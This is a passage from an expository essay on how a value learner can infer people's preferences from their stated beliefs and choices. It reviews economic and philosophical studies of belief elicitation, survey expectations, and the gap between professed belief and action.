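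The method assumes that she doesn't care about the treatment itself once she knows the outcome, that she believes the stated odds of getting the drug, and that she thinks the placebo has no effect. Her choices may show that one of these assumptions is false, but they can never show that all three are true. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are still easier to defend than the assumption that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers. If no trial is available, the researcher could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery but has a 50 percent chance of being a charlatan, then ask how likely the doctor is to be a real expert if her husband recovers and if he doesn't.

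The results can be very sensitive to her answers. If she said 0.45 instead of 0.4, her estimated belief in his recovery without the drug would fall from 10 to about 6 percent, and the relative value of a dollar would rise from 81 to nearly 150. A method like this needs people to report probabilities precisely.

### What people do when they see the payments

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report their beliefs precisely even when they have nothing to hide. They studied the version of the quadratic rule that pays in chances of a prize, which many economists had come to prefer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as eight in ten, and then stated the chance that the urn was red. The researchers told them in the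 instructions that an accurate answer gave them the best chance of winning the 8-dollar prize.

One group of about 60 students also saw how each possible answer would affect their chances, and they gave a false answer 41.5 percent of the time. Another group of 60 received the same assurance about accuracy but didn't see the numbers, and they gave a false answer only 21.7 percent of the time. The difference was larger when the true probability was not 0.5, with rates of 52.8 percent and 20.3 percent. In the group that saw the numbers, false answers were more often too close to 0.5 than too extreme.

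The students gave up little by doing this. If the true probability is 0.8, answering 0.7 reduces the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent. It also raises the chance of winning if the urn turns out to be blue from 36 to 51 percent, which may feel like useful insurance. One student said they mostly stayed near 50 because that gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

Results from further groups helped to show that the numerical information about payments caused the false answers. When students learned about the payments through feedback after each round, false answers rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false answers to 32.5 percent. Danz and colleagues also gave 162 people a choice among the same pairs of chances without asking them for a probability.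 Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

These errors can distort what researchers conclude about people's values. An earlier experiment found that women were less likely than men to enter a tournament for solving arithmetic problems. A woman might stay out because she expects to lose or because she dislikes competing, so the researchers needed to know how confident she was. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment, again showing the numbers to only some participants.

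Among those who didn't see the numbers, women rated their chance of coming first 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well. They were also 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and taking confidence into account reduced this gap to 15 points. Among those who saw the numbers, the gap in confidence was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from random variation, and taking it into account did not reduce the gap in entry. A researcher who had only this second group's answers would have attributed too much of the gap in entry to a dislike of competition.

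Other payment rules seem to have the same weakness. Danz and colleagues found that showing people the payments under the ordinary quadratic rule raised false answers from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) tested the BDM method, in which a random draw decides whether a person bets on the event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning. People gave more false answers when they saw the incentives, apparently because they misunderstood them. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

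Paying for accuracy can still be worthwhile, since earlier studies generally found that people answered better with incentives than without them. Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions, so that a wrong answer costs more. For example, if theory predicts that someone's choice changes at a probability of 30 percent, a researcher can ask only whether they think the probability is above or below that.

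For Alice, the useful threshold is a 25 percent chance of having the better hand. The observer could let her choose between a prize if she has the better hand and a lottery with a 25 percent chance of the same prize. If she thinks she has an 80 percent chance of being ahead, choosing the lottery would lower her estimated chance of getting the prize by 55 percentage points. To have reason to choose truthfully, she would still have to value the prize equally whether she wins or loses the hand, and care more about it than about keeping her secret.

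### Catching people in a lie

In *Using lying to detect human values*, a post from March 2018, Armstrong considered looking for signs of dishonesty instead of paying for honesty. People who claim values they don't have often hesitate or grimace. Armstrong had argued that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's values from its behaviour, so he was puzzled that people would show signs of lying about something nobody else could check.

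Armstrong answered that people have a model of their own values, which evolution reused to help them understand others. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about either produces the same reactions. He proposed training an AI to recognise lies about facts, then applying it to statements about values. He acknowledged that this needs the normative assumption that lies about values resemble lies about facts.

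Armstrong's theorem still applies to this proposal. Grimaces are part of a person's policy, so a planner that ignored the person's values could produce the same grimaces. His new assumption is narrower than the assumption that people are rational, and perhaps easier to believe, but we couldn't test it without already knowing what some people value.

To train the AI, researchers would also need to know what people believe, because an honest mistake is not a lie. They could do this by asking about things people have just seen, such as the colour of a card.

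A lie detector might be more useful for the question about beliefs that the commenter under the poker example had in mind. Whether Alice expected to win is already a question about the cards, so we wouldn't have to assume that she lies about her values the same way she lies about the cards. Suppose she would say "I am ahead" nine times in ten whichever goal she had, so we could learn nothing about her goal from her words alone. If a detector flagged 80 percent of lies and 20 percent of true statements, and did not flag hers, the probability that she wants money would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. But a poker player may be unusually good at hiding what she thinks of her cards.

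A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that people who claim values they obviously don't have are often sincere. Someone may believe he is an animal lover and fail to notice how he treats animals, so a lie detector would not flag his claim. Another comment was that "I value animals" conveys very little, and that it would be more informative to know whether someone values animals more than economic growth.

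### When Alice doesn't know what she wants

Alice may also be unable to say what she wants because she hasn't made up her mind. Another commenter under the poker example thought this was especially likely if money and Bob appealed to her almost equally. If she ended up with Bob, she would decide that she had wanted him all along.

Suppose she is as unsure as the software was about k, the value she puts on a dollar for Bob relative to a dollar for herself. She thinks k is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If she has a 0.9 chance of winning, she is indifferent between calling and folding, just as she would be if she knew that k was exactly 1.

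If she thinks it slightly more likely than not that she wants money, and gives k = 0 a probability of 0.6, calling is worth 0.6 × 260 − 0.4 × 260 = 52 on average. So she calls, and truthfully says that she expected to win. An observer who reasons as before will conclude that she wants money, but by her own estimate there is a 40 percent chance that she doesn't. The observer should therefore also ask how sure she is about what she wants. She can answer that truthfully, even though she couldn't honestly choose between "money" and "Bob".

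This treats her values as something she has yet to discover, which may be wrong. If she spends the evening with Bob and grows fond of him, she may have discovered what she always wanted, or her values may have changed. Either way, what she says the next morning is poor evidence of what she wanted when she called. She may also misremember how confident she was about her cards, so it is better to ask her before Bob shows his.

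## What have economists learned about preferences by asking for expectations?

Paying people for accurate forecasts works only if someone can later check the forecasts. We could check a student's guess at what she would earn as an engineer only if she became one, and then only years later. So economists who study decisions about schooling, careers or contraception usually have to ask people what they expect without paying for accuracy. For much of the twentieth century, most of these economists preferred not to ask people about their expectations.

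Many explanations can fit the same choices, and economists had usually settled on one by assuming rational expectations. In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2004) argued that this was a mistake. He thought it had contributed to "a crisis of credibility", because researchers could rarely defend the assumption. He wanted them to ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices.

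Manski's main example is the decision to go to college. Economists assume that young people weigh what they expect to gain from it, but well-known studies made very different assumptions about those expectations. One from 1971 assumed that each student expected to earn the average income of earlier students who had chosen the same subject. Another, from 1979, assumed that young people knew how income depended on ability, sex and military service. A third, by Manski and David Wise in 1983, assumed that they judged a college by their own test scores and the average score of its students.

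These assumptions affect what a researcher concludes about values. Suppose college adds 20,000 dollars a year to the earnings of able students and 5,000 to those of weaker students, but nobody takes their own ability into account, so everyone expects the average gain of 12,500. If both groups face the same costs, they enrol at the same rate. A researcher who assumes that students know their own prospects will see that able students enrol no more often even though they gain four times as much, and may conclude that students don't care about money. Manski showed that this mistake is possible even when students do care about money.

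He also doubted that young people could have correct expectations about the gains from college. They would have to solve the same problem as labour economists, who disagree about the answer. Neither group can observe what a graduate would have earned without a degree.

### Fairness or caution?

Manski's other example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. But a selfish proposer might also offer half if she expected the other player to reject anything less.

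Manski worked out the best offer for two kinds of proposer under each of three beliefs. One kind wants as much money as possible, and the other cares equally about both players' winnings (formally, she maximises the product of the two amounts). With 100 dollars to divide, they would make the following offers.

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
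|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty at 50 dollars | 25 | 50 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty at 50 dollars | 50 | 50 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to certainty only at 100 dollars | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half. If one of them told us her belief, we would know which row she was in. Her offer would show that she is fair if she is in the first row and selfish if she is in the third. In the second row both kinds of proposer offer half, so we would also need to see her play another game in which the two kinds behave differently.

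### Why economists stopped asking

Manski looked for the evidence behind economists' hostility to questions about expectations and found little. In 1946, Fritz Machlup criticised colleagues who were interviewing businessmen about their expected costs and revenues. In the 1950s and early 1960s, other economists found that people's verbal descriptions of their financial prospects did little to help predict what they would buy. Manski thinks the profession drew too broad a conclusion from these episodes.

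People use words differently, so two workers who both say they are "fairly likely" to lose their jobs may have quite different chances in mind. In 1966 Thomas Juster, whose earlier work had helped discredit the verbal questions, asked consumers for the probability that they would buy a car or a household appliance. Their answers predicted purchases better than a plain yes or no. Economists began collecting such probabilities systematically only about 25 years later.

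People were as willing to answer questions that asked for a percent chance as the traditional verbal ones, and they used the whole scale. When Manski started asking such questions in the early 1990s, sceptics told him that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100 percent.

Survey answers also show where it would be wrong to assume that people's expectations are correct. In a 1994 national survey, American workers' average estimate of their chance of lacking health insurance a year later was close to the share who lacked it in 1995. But men put their chance of being burgled within a year at 16 percent on average, and only about 5 percent of men in the 1995 survey reported a burglary. Suppose a man who believes his chance is 16 percent pays 80 dollars for a lock that he thinks will certainly prevent a burglary for a year. He must count a burglary as a loss of at least 500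 dollars. An economist who assumed that he knew the actual rate of about 5 percent would infer a loss of at least 1,600 dollars.

### Choices with later consequences

Inferring preferences is harder when a choice pays off later. Suppose Lena is thinking of moving to a city. The move would cost her m units of utility this year. With probability q it would lead next year to a job worth B more to her than the one she has now, and otherwise she would return to her old job, no worse off than if she had stayed. If β is her discount factor, the weight she puts on next year relative to this year, she moves when

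βqB > m

Suppose we learn that she is indifferent, so the two sides are equal. If β is 0.9, q is 0.5 and B is 10, the move must cost her 4.5. But the cost would also be 4.5 if she were certain of the job and gave next year half as much weight.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the general extent of this ambiguity, building on a result John Rust published in 1994. In their model, people choose repeatedly among several options, and their choices also depend on random influences that the researcher can't see. To recover utilities from these choices, the researcher must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future utility of one reference option. Whatever the researcher assumes about these, exactly one set of utilities for the other options will fit the data, so the data can't show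 that the assumptions are wrong. Magnac and Thesmar also assume that people's expectations are correct. Without that assumption, the researcher must fix people's beliefs as well.

As a result, we can always explain the choices of someone who plans ahead by assuming instead that she cares only about the present. Lena might be indifferent because she gives next year no weight and doesn't mind moving.

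The reference option causes trouble because its utility can vary with a person's circumstances. In a single choice, we can set one option's utility at zero, since only differences matter. In choices over time, setting it at zero in every circumstance is a substantive assumption. Lena will have a job next year wherever she lives. If a researcher made working the reference option and set its utility at zero everywhere, B would be zero, and Lena's indifference would imply that moving itself did not reduce her utility. The assumption does reduce the number of unknowns. In Rawat and Rust's ten-state problem, it cuts the unknown rewards from thirty to twenty, which is also how many numbers behaviour determines.

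If we ask Lena about her chances of getting the job, we learn q, but not how patient she is or how much she would enjoy the job, which are facts about her values. We could learn more from many people's answers and choices. If everyone had Lena's tastes, and those who put their chances above 50 percent moved while those who put them below stayed, we could infer that m is half of βB. We still could not tell how much of βB is due to patience and how much to the appeal of the job.

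Researchers usually choose a value for the discount factor rather than estimate it. Some have tried to estimate it using something that affects people's future prospects but not their present enjoyment, such as a factory opening next year in the city Lena is considering. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that, contrary to common intuition, this approach does not generally identify a single value.

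Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the prediction we want to make. Suppose Lena's chance of getting the job falls from 0.5 to 0.1. She will now stay at home if β is 0.9, B is 10 and m is 4.5, but she will still be indifferent if B and m are both zero. Manski adds that to predict how people will respond to a new policy, we may also need to know how it will change their expectations, and economists knew little about that.

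### Contraception and careers

*Pill, Patch, or Shot?* (Delavande, 2008) was one of the first studies to estimate preferences from stated expectations. Delavande interviewed a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago about their contraceptive choices. For each method, she asked how likely they thought outcomes were, such as pregnancy, a sexually transmitted disease or side effects. She then estimated how much weight the women gave to each outcome, using a model in which each woman usually chooses the method with the highest expected utility given her own expectations. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval were among the most important considerations.

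In an earlier version of the paper, *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she reported that the women's expectations were accurate on average but varied widely. An economist who assumed every woman held the average belief could therefore misjudge what individual women wanted. Suppose one woman puts her yearly risk of pregnancy at 4 percent with the pill and 20 percent with condoms, and another puts it at 12 percent with the pill and 8 percent with condoms. The averages are 8 percent with the pill and 14 percent with condoms. If both women care only about avoiding pregnancy, the first will choose the pill and the second will choose condoms. To an economist using the averages, the second would seem to have accepted a higher risk because she disliked the pill or valued something else about condoms.

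Delavande considered data on expectations essential for separating preferences from beliefs in this setting. The most recent work on the subject is *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

A further difficulty in studying career choice is that earnings records show only what people earn in the occupation they chose. Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues (2020), in *Ex ante returns and occupational choice*, dealt with this by asking male undergraduates at Duke University what they would expect to earn in various occupations, including ones they might never enter. They also asked how likely the students were to choose each occupation. Both kinds of answer were highly informative about the students' later earnings and occupations.

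The students tended to favour occupations in which they expected to gain more than others would. Because of this sorting, a researcher who assumes that everyone faces the same earnings can overestimate how much people value the other attractions of a job. Suppose one student expects to earn 120,000 dollars a year in law and 50,000 in teaching, while another expects 70,000 in law and 60,000 in teaching. The first becomes a lawyer and the second a teacher. The average gap between law and teaching is 40,000 dollars, so a researcher who applied it to everyone would infer that the teacher valued the other attractions of teaching at 40,000 a year or more. The teacher's own estimates imply only that he values them at 10,000 or more. Arcidiacono and colleagues still found that considerations other than money were important in the students' choices.

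### How much do students care about pay?

Comparing people by their stated beliefs can also lead to mistakes, because people with different beliefs may have different tastes. A student who loves engineering may work hard at it and so expect to earn more from it than her classmates would. If she plans to study engineering, it may look as though the money attracted her.

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, designed an experiment to get around this problem. In 2010 they surveyed students at New York University and analysed 488 of their responses. They grouped degree subjects into four categories and added dropping out as a fifth. For each category, they asked students for the percent chance that they would end up in it, and what they would expect to earn at 30 if they did and worked full time. They also asked about the students' ability, working hours, chances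 of marrying and what a spouse might earn. They then showed the students what American workers and graduates actually earned, and asked for their expectations again.

On average, students had overestimated the earnings of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 percent. After seeing the true figures, they tended to revise their own expected earnings in the direction of the correction.

Using only the first set of answers, Wiswall and Zafar estimated an equation of roughly this form, in which π is the stated chance of completing a subject, w is expected earnings and h stands for humanities:

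ln(π/πₕ) = e · ln(w/wₕ) + taste

The estimate of e was about 1.6, so among students who expected to earn 10 percent more from a subject relative to humanities, the chance of completing it relative to humanities was about 16 percent higher. But part of this difference could have come from taste. When the researchers instead compared each student's answers before and after receiving the information, any taste that had stayed the same cancelled out. The estimate of e fell to 0.15, so a 10 percent increase in expected earnings raised the relative chance by only about 1.4 percent.

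The lower figure is imprecise and not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.144). Excluding students who had changed their expected earnings by more than 50,000 dollars raised it to 0.275, which was statistically significant but still far below 1.6. The information may also have affected more than expected earnings. For example, it may have made students pay more attention to money or suspect that a highly paid subject would be dull.

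Wiswall and Zafar also estimated a fuller model, which covered earnings over a working life and students' uncertainty about them. In this model, a 1 percent increase in expected earnings in every year raised the chance of completing a given subject by 0.04 to 0.06 percent. When they assumed that students were indifferent to risk, the estimated response was several times larger. Students were more uncertain about their earnings in business and engineering, so a model that ignored risk overstated how attractive those subjects were to risk-averse students.

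They did not estimate the same model with assumed expectations, so their results don't show directly what difference the students' answers made. The nearest comparison is a study of French students by Magali Beffy and colleagues, which relied on observed earnings and found responses of 0.09 to 0.12. Although the students and methods differed, both studies suggest that pay has little influence on the choice of subject. Someone who had asked the New York students about their expectations only once would have concluded that pay mattered much more.

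According to Wiswall and Zafar, taste explained most of the students' choices. But in their model, taste means whatever the students' other answers don't explain, including the difficulty of switching subjects late in a degree. It may also include beliefs the researchers didn't ask about. A student who avoids engineering because she wrongly expects to have no friends on the course would appear to dislike engineering.

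The experiment also measured only what students said they would probably study. Whether people act on the beliefs they state is a separate question.

### Faults in the answers

People usually round probabilities to the nearest 5 percent, except close to 0 and 100. They also answer 50 more often than 40, 45, 55 or 60, though Manski did not consider the excess very large. But 50 is ambiguous, because it can mean "as likely as not" or "I have no idea". If the man with the 80-dollar lock had said 50 percent because he had no idea, we would conclude that a burglary might cost him as little as 160 dollars.

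Manski's remedy is to let people give a range. If the man answered "10 to 40 percent", we could say that he bought the lock because he counted a burglary as a loss of at least some amount between 200 and 800 dollars. This is less precise, but it doesn't attribute to him a belief he may not hold. Manski expected that people who still answered 50 percent when allowed to give a range would actually believe the chance was 50 percent.

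Some stated expectations are hard to take literally. In 1997, Americans aged 15 and 16 estimated, on average, that they had a 20 percent chance of dying before age 20, when the true figure was about 0.4 percent. Their answers to most other questions, such as whether they would finish school, were sensible.

Answers of 0 and 100 percent cause a different problem. Before seeing the earnings figures, more than half of the students in New York gave one of these answers for engineering and computer science. Zero has no logarithm, so Wiswall and Zafar replaced it with 0.1 percent. A student who moved from 0 to 1 percent therefore counted as having become ten times as likely to choose the subject, the same as a student who moved from 5 to 50 percent. If they had used 0.01 percent instead, the first student would have counted as a hundred times as likely.

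Answers can be consistent without being accurate. Some students in New York gave their expectations twice without receiving any new information, and their answers barely changed. This suggests the answers contained little random error, but a student who misunderstood the question could have given the same wrong answer both times.

The wording of a question can also change which belief people report. When Manski and Jeff Dominitz asked high school students in Wisconsin what they would earn with and without a college degree, they avoided saying "suppose you choose to go to college". A student who hears those words might reason that she would go only if her grades improved, and give the earnings of someone with better grades. Her answer would overstate what she now expects college to do for her. So the questions gave no reason why she might end up with or without a degree, but the researchers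 were not certain that the students understood the distinction.

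## Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Suppose Alice sincerely says that she is ahead, having worked out how unlikely Bob's straight flush is. But when she has to act, Bob's confidence unsettles her, and she plays on a hunch that she is behind. If she calls on that hunch, she wants Bob to win the money. She hasn't lied, and she has chosen well given her hunch. But an observer who combines her call with her stated belief will wrongly conclude that she wants the money for herself, because she acted on a different belief.

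Let c be the probability that the belief behind her action falls on the same side of one in four as the belief she states. If money and Bob's favour were equally likely motives to begin with, and she says she is ahead and calls, the probability that she wants money is

c / (c + (1 − c)) = c

At c = 0.75, her answer and her call together make it 75 percent likely that she wants money, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the hunch comes and goes at random, the odds rise to 27 to 1 after three hands in which she says she is ahead and calls. But if the same hunch governs every hand, they stay at 3 to 1 however long she plays.

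### Players who ignore their own predictions

Economists can study this with laboratory games because they set the payoffs. They ask each player what she expects her opponent to do, then check whether her move would earn her the most money, on average, if she were right. Such a move is a best response to her stated belief.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-player games once each, with three actions available to each player. On average, players chose the best action given their own stated beliefs about their opponent in just over half of the games, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. Even after allowing for random error in a statistical model, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both the players' actions and their stated beliefs. The stated beliefs showed deeper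 strategic thinking than the actions did. An earlier version of the paper reports that players seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when predicting the opponent's action than when choosing their own.

In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Rey-Biel (2005) used a game that shows how this could happen. Two players divide £12, and each cell gives the row player's share first.

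| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **Middle** | 2, 10 | 11, 1 | 3, 9 |
| **Down** | 1, 11 | 10, 2 | 3, 9 |

A row player who looks only at her own payoffs, and treats the three columns as equally likely, will choose Middle because of the £11 payoff. If she looks at her opponent's payoffs, she will notice that Right always pays him more than Centre. She should then expect him to choose Left or Right, and Up is better for her against either.

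On average, the row players predicted that 46 percent of their opponents would choose Left, 9 percent Centre and 45 percent Right. Suppose someone chooses Middle without thinking about her opponent, and only afterwards thinks about him and states this belief. Under that belief, her expected payoff is £3.26 from Middle and £4.55 from Up. Because the two players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, she seems to have given £1.29 to a stranger, and an observer who trusts her answer might conclude that she is generous.

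In this game the observer can notice the mistake. A player who valued a pound for her opponent above a pound for herself would have chosen Down, which leaves her only £2.72. Middle is her best choice only if she doesn't care who gets the money. Alice has just two options, so some value of k will fit whatever she says and does.

Rey-Biel's players seldom made this mistake, and 38 of the 40 row players chose Up. He recruited 80 students with no background in economics or game theory to play ten such games once each, and 73 percent of their moves were best responses. Whether they stated their beliefs before or after moving made no difference. The published study, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reports a figure of 67 percent over a set of ten games.

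Rey-Biel suggests three reasons why his players were more consistent than those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker. His payoffs added up to the same total in every outcome, so nobody had to weigh her own gain against a larger total for both players. The payoffs were small whole numbers, which makes a best response easier to work out. And he asked how many of ten opponents would choose each action, rather than the probability that one opponent would. He changed all three at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered.

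### Mistake or preference?

A move that doesn't maximise expected money may still be the right one for the person who makes it. In another of Rey-Biel's games, the row player could take a certain £5. Given the average prediction, another row had an expected payoff of £5.25 but might pay only £2. Of the 40 row players, 37 took the certain £5. For many of them, it also had the higher expected payoff under their own stated beliefs. But a player who held the average belief and took the £5 counts as failing to best respond, even though she may just dislike risk.

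A value learner is trying to discover preferences such as a player's dislike of risk, and it will miss them if it treats every move that doesn't fit her stated beliefs as a mistake. But if it explains every such move by a preference, it will wrongly attribute generosity to players who merely forgot to think about their opponents.

In the usual model of random error, people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. Rey-Biel's row players lost, on average, 11 percent of the most they could have lost. This figure is low mainly because they departed from a best response in just 27 percent of cases. They would have lost the same amount if they had chosen the middling option in each of those cases, at its average cost. So the low cost of some mistakes doesn't seem to explain much of the inconsistency in these games.

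### Beliefs that follow the action

*An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) gives the best evidence in favour of asking people what they believe. In its main experiment, 28 students each played a two-action game 60 times against the same opponent. Before each move, they stated the probability of each of the opponent's actions, and a quadratic scoring rule rewarded them for accuracy. About 75 percent of their moves were best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with 50 percent for random play.

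Researchers who don't ask players what they believe usually assume that players expect the opponent to repeat his last move, or to choose each action as often as he has so far. Only about 55 percent of the students' moves were best responses to beliefs of either kind. These assumed beliefs explain the students' play much less well than the beliefs they stated.

Some students may have chosen an action first and then stated a belief to justify it. Nyarko and Schotter reply that if students had based their moves on how often the opponent had played each action in the past, and then invented beliefs to match, their moves should have fitted those frequencies too, but often they did not. This rules out only one hidden reason for choosing an action. If Alice calls because she wants Bob to win, and then persuades herself that she has the better hand, her stated belief will fit her call perfectly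 without revealing her motive. High consistency is therefore only weak evidence that the stated belief caused the action.

### Beliefs that won't hold still

Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, propose that people often have no settled probability to report. Someone betting on a football match may put her team's chance of winning at 60 percent during a conversation and at 33 percent on the way home, though she has learned nothing new. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs, some more likely to come to mind than others. She draws one when she acts and draws again when someone asks what she believes.

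Suppose there are two options, and each draw has a probability ε of pointing to the wrong one. Her action fits her answer if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

If ε is 0.2, the action and the answer agree 68 percent of the time. An ε of about 0.15 would produce the 75 percent agreement in Nyarko and Schotter's game. A modest amount of wavering can produce a lot of inconsistency because it affects both the action and the answer.

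To test the idea, 55 participants each made 24 choices among four boxes. They won €7 if they avoided the box that a randomly selected person had picked in an earlier experiment. Before choosing, they saw up to 360 of the earlier choices. When one box was best given a participant's stated belief, the participant chose it 68 percent of the time.

Showing people more of the earlier choices did not make them more consistent overall. It made them more consistent when their stated belief agreed with the information about which box was safest, but less consistent when the two disagreed, perhaps because it lowered their confidence without changing their minds. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli repeated the belief question after a seven-second pause. Participants often gave different probabilities, though they had seen nothing new.

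The four experiments are easier to compare after correcting for chance. The last column below gives the share of moves that stated beliefs would have to guide to produce the results if people chose all their other moves at random.

| Study | Actions to choose from | Best responses | Share guided by stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 51% |
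| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 58% |

The calculation is crude because people who ignore their stated beliefs don't choose at random. But it shows that Nyarko and Schotter's 75 percent is no more impressive than Rey-Biel's 67 percent.

If Alice's beliefs waver in this way, an observer should ask her more than once. Suppose she puts her chance above one in four on four occasions out of five. Then the belief behind her call was about 80 percent likely to be above one in four, so her call makes it about 80 percent likely that she wants money. An observer who asked only once would have missed this doubt. Asking repeatedly doesn't help with players who think about the opponent only when someone asks, because they would give the same thoughtful answer every time and still not have used it when they played.

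### Investors who barely respond

Laboratory games are unfamiliar and the stakes are small, so it is useful that Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, studied people investing their own savings. They surveyed clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, every two months from 2017, received about 2,000 replies each time, and matched the replies to the clients' accounts. Investors who expected higher returns from the stock market held more stocks, but an extra percentage point of expected return over the next year went with only about 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in stocks.

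A standard formula for how much a rational investor should put into stocks is

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γσ²)

where σ² is the variance of stock returns and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With a typical σ of 20 percent a year, an investor with a γ of 4 should add about 6 percentage points to her stocks for each extra point of expected return. To explain a response of 0.7 points, γ would have to be about 36.

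An investor who disliked risk that much, and expected stocks to beat a savings account by 4 points a year, would put less than 3 percent of her money into them. The clients in the survey held most of their savings in stocks. An investor with the same 4-point expectation who keeps 60 percent in stocks has a γ of about 1.7. The two calculations use the same formula and the same kind of answer, but one implies that investors are extremely averse to risk and the other that they are fairly willing to take it.

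The timing of trades explains part of the weak response. Changes in a client's beliefs did not predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, they predicted the direction and size of the trade. If a client last traded three years ago, her portfolio largely reflects what she believed then, so an observer who compares it with her answer today is again using the wrong belief. Giglio and colleagues also found a stronger response among clients who paid more attention to their accounts, traded more often or felt surer of their beliefs.

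Inattention is only part of the explanation. In *Insensitive Investors*, Charles, Frydman and Kilic (2024) found a similarly weak response in an experiment where participants stated expectations and then valued an asset. They argue that people can't work out precisely what their expectations imply an asset is worth, so their valuations move too little when their expectations change. If so, the investor holds the belief she states and tries to act on it. An observer who knew how imprecise her calculation was could correct for this, but one who assumed it was exact would mistake her imprecision for a fear of losses.

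### The man who drove to a closed bridge

Philosophers disagree not only about which of a person's beliefs produced an action, but also about which of them counts as her belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes Ben, a driver who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He drives towards it anyway on each of the next two mornings, though if asked at breakfast he would have said it was closed. An observer who combined that answer with his route would have to conclude that he wanted to drive to a closed bridge. An observer who saw only his route, and assumed he thought the bridge was open, would correctly infer that he wanted to get to work.

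In Schwitzgebel's main example, Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a clever remark from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant is capable than she would for a white applicant.

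Suppose an employer says that Black and white people are equally capable, but her reactions suggest that she believes otherwise. She passes over the best applicant, who is Black. If we go by her stated belief, it seems that she doesn't want a Black colleague or doesn't care about ability. If we go by the belief her reactions suggest, she wants the most capable person but has misjudged who that is. An assistant that accepted the first explanation and respected her apparent values would help her discriminate. If it accepted the second, it would hide the applicants' names to help her judge their ability, and she would probably be grateful.

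Schwitzgebel surveys several views of what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman holds that she believes in equality, and that her contrary reactions come from something less than belief. Tamar Gendler agrees that she believes in equality and calls the contrary reactions "alief", a habitual and automatic response that evidence doesn't easily change. On either view, the stated belief belongs in the belief-value pair, and the observer has to describe her habits separately, as part of the planner that turns her values into actions. David Hunter instead holds that she has the racist belief her conduct displays, although she wishes she didn't. On his view, the belief in the pair is the one she acts on, and the observer may not be able to learn it by asking her, even if she answers sincerely.

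Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet neither quite believes in equality nor quite fails to. To believe something is to be disposed to speak, reason, feel and act in many ways that fit it, and she has only some of these dispositions. He thinks we should describe the respects in which she acts like someone who believes it and those in which she doesn't. An observer trying to learn her values would then have to choose the belief that suits each action, using her professed view to explain how she argues in a seminar and a different one to explain whom she hires.

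This doesn't mean that she is half sure. Schwitzgebel points out that Juliet may be extremely confident that the races are equal, and willing to bet on it at long odds. A scoring rule would therefore get her to report her probability honestly, but that probability would have little to do with how she treats applicants.

But if we use the belief that guides her conduct, we need a way to identify it. Inferring it from whom she hires would bring back the original problem, since a distaste for Black colleagues could lead to the same decisions. Her surprise at a clever remark is better evidence, because it depends much more on what she expected than on what she wants.

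### Believing something without knowing what follows

The philosopher Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, gives less weight to conduct, arguing that people can fully believe something and still fail to act on it because they don't know what acting on it would involve. Many people accept that all life on Earth has a common ancestor, but they learned it from a teacher and couldn't say much about what follows from it. Even students who have taken college courses on evolution tend to reason in ways that conflict with it. Levy says he finds it hard to know exactly how to act on his belief that all people are equal.

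In other cases, Levy thinks, people don't hold the beliefs they report. They may be joking, showing loyalty to a party, or wrong about their own minds. His example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a named pizzeria in Washington. If the polls were right, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance, yet hardly anyone did anything about it. If these people did believe the story, their inaction would suggest that they didn't care about abused children. Levy thinks it far more likely that most of them never believed it, and he cites researchers who flagged 55 percent of its professed believers as probably insincere.

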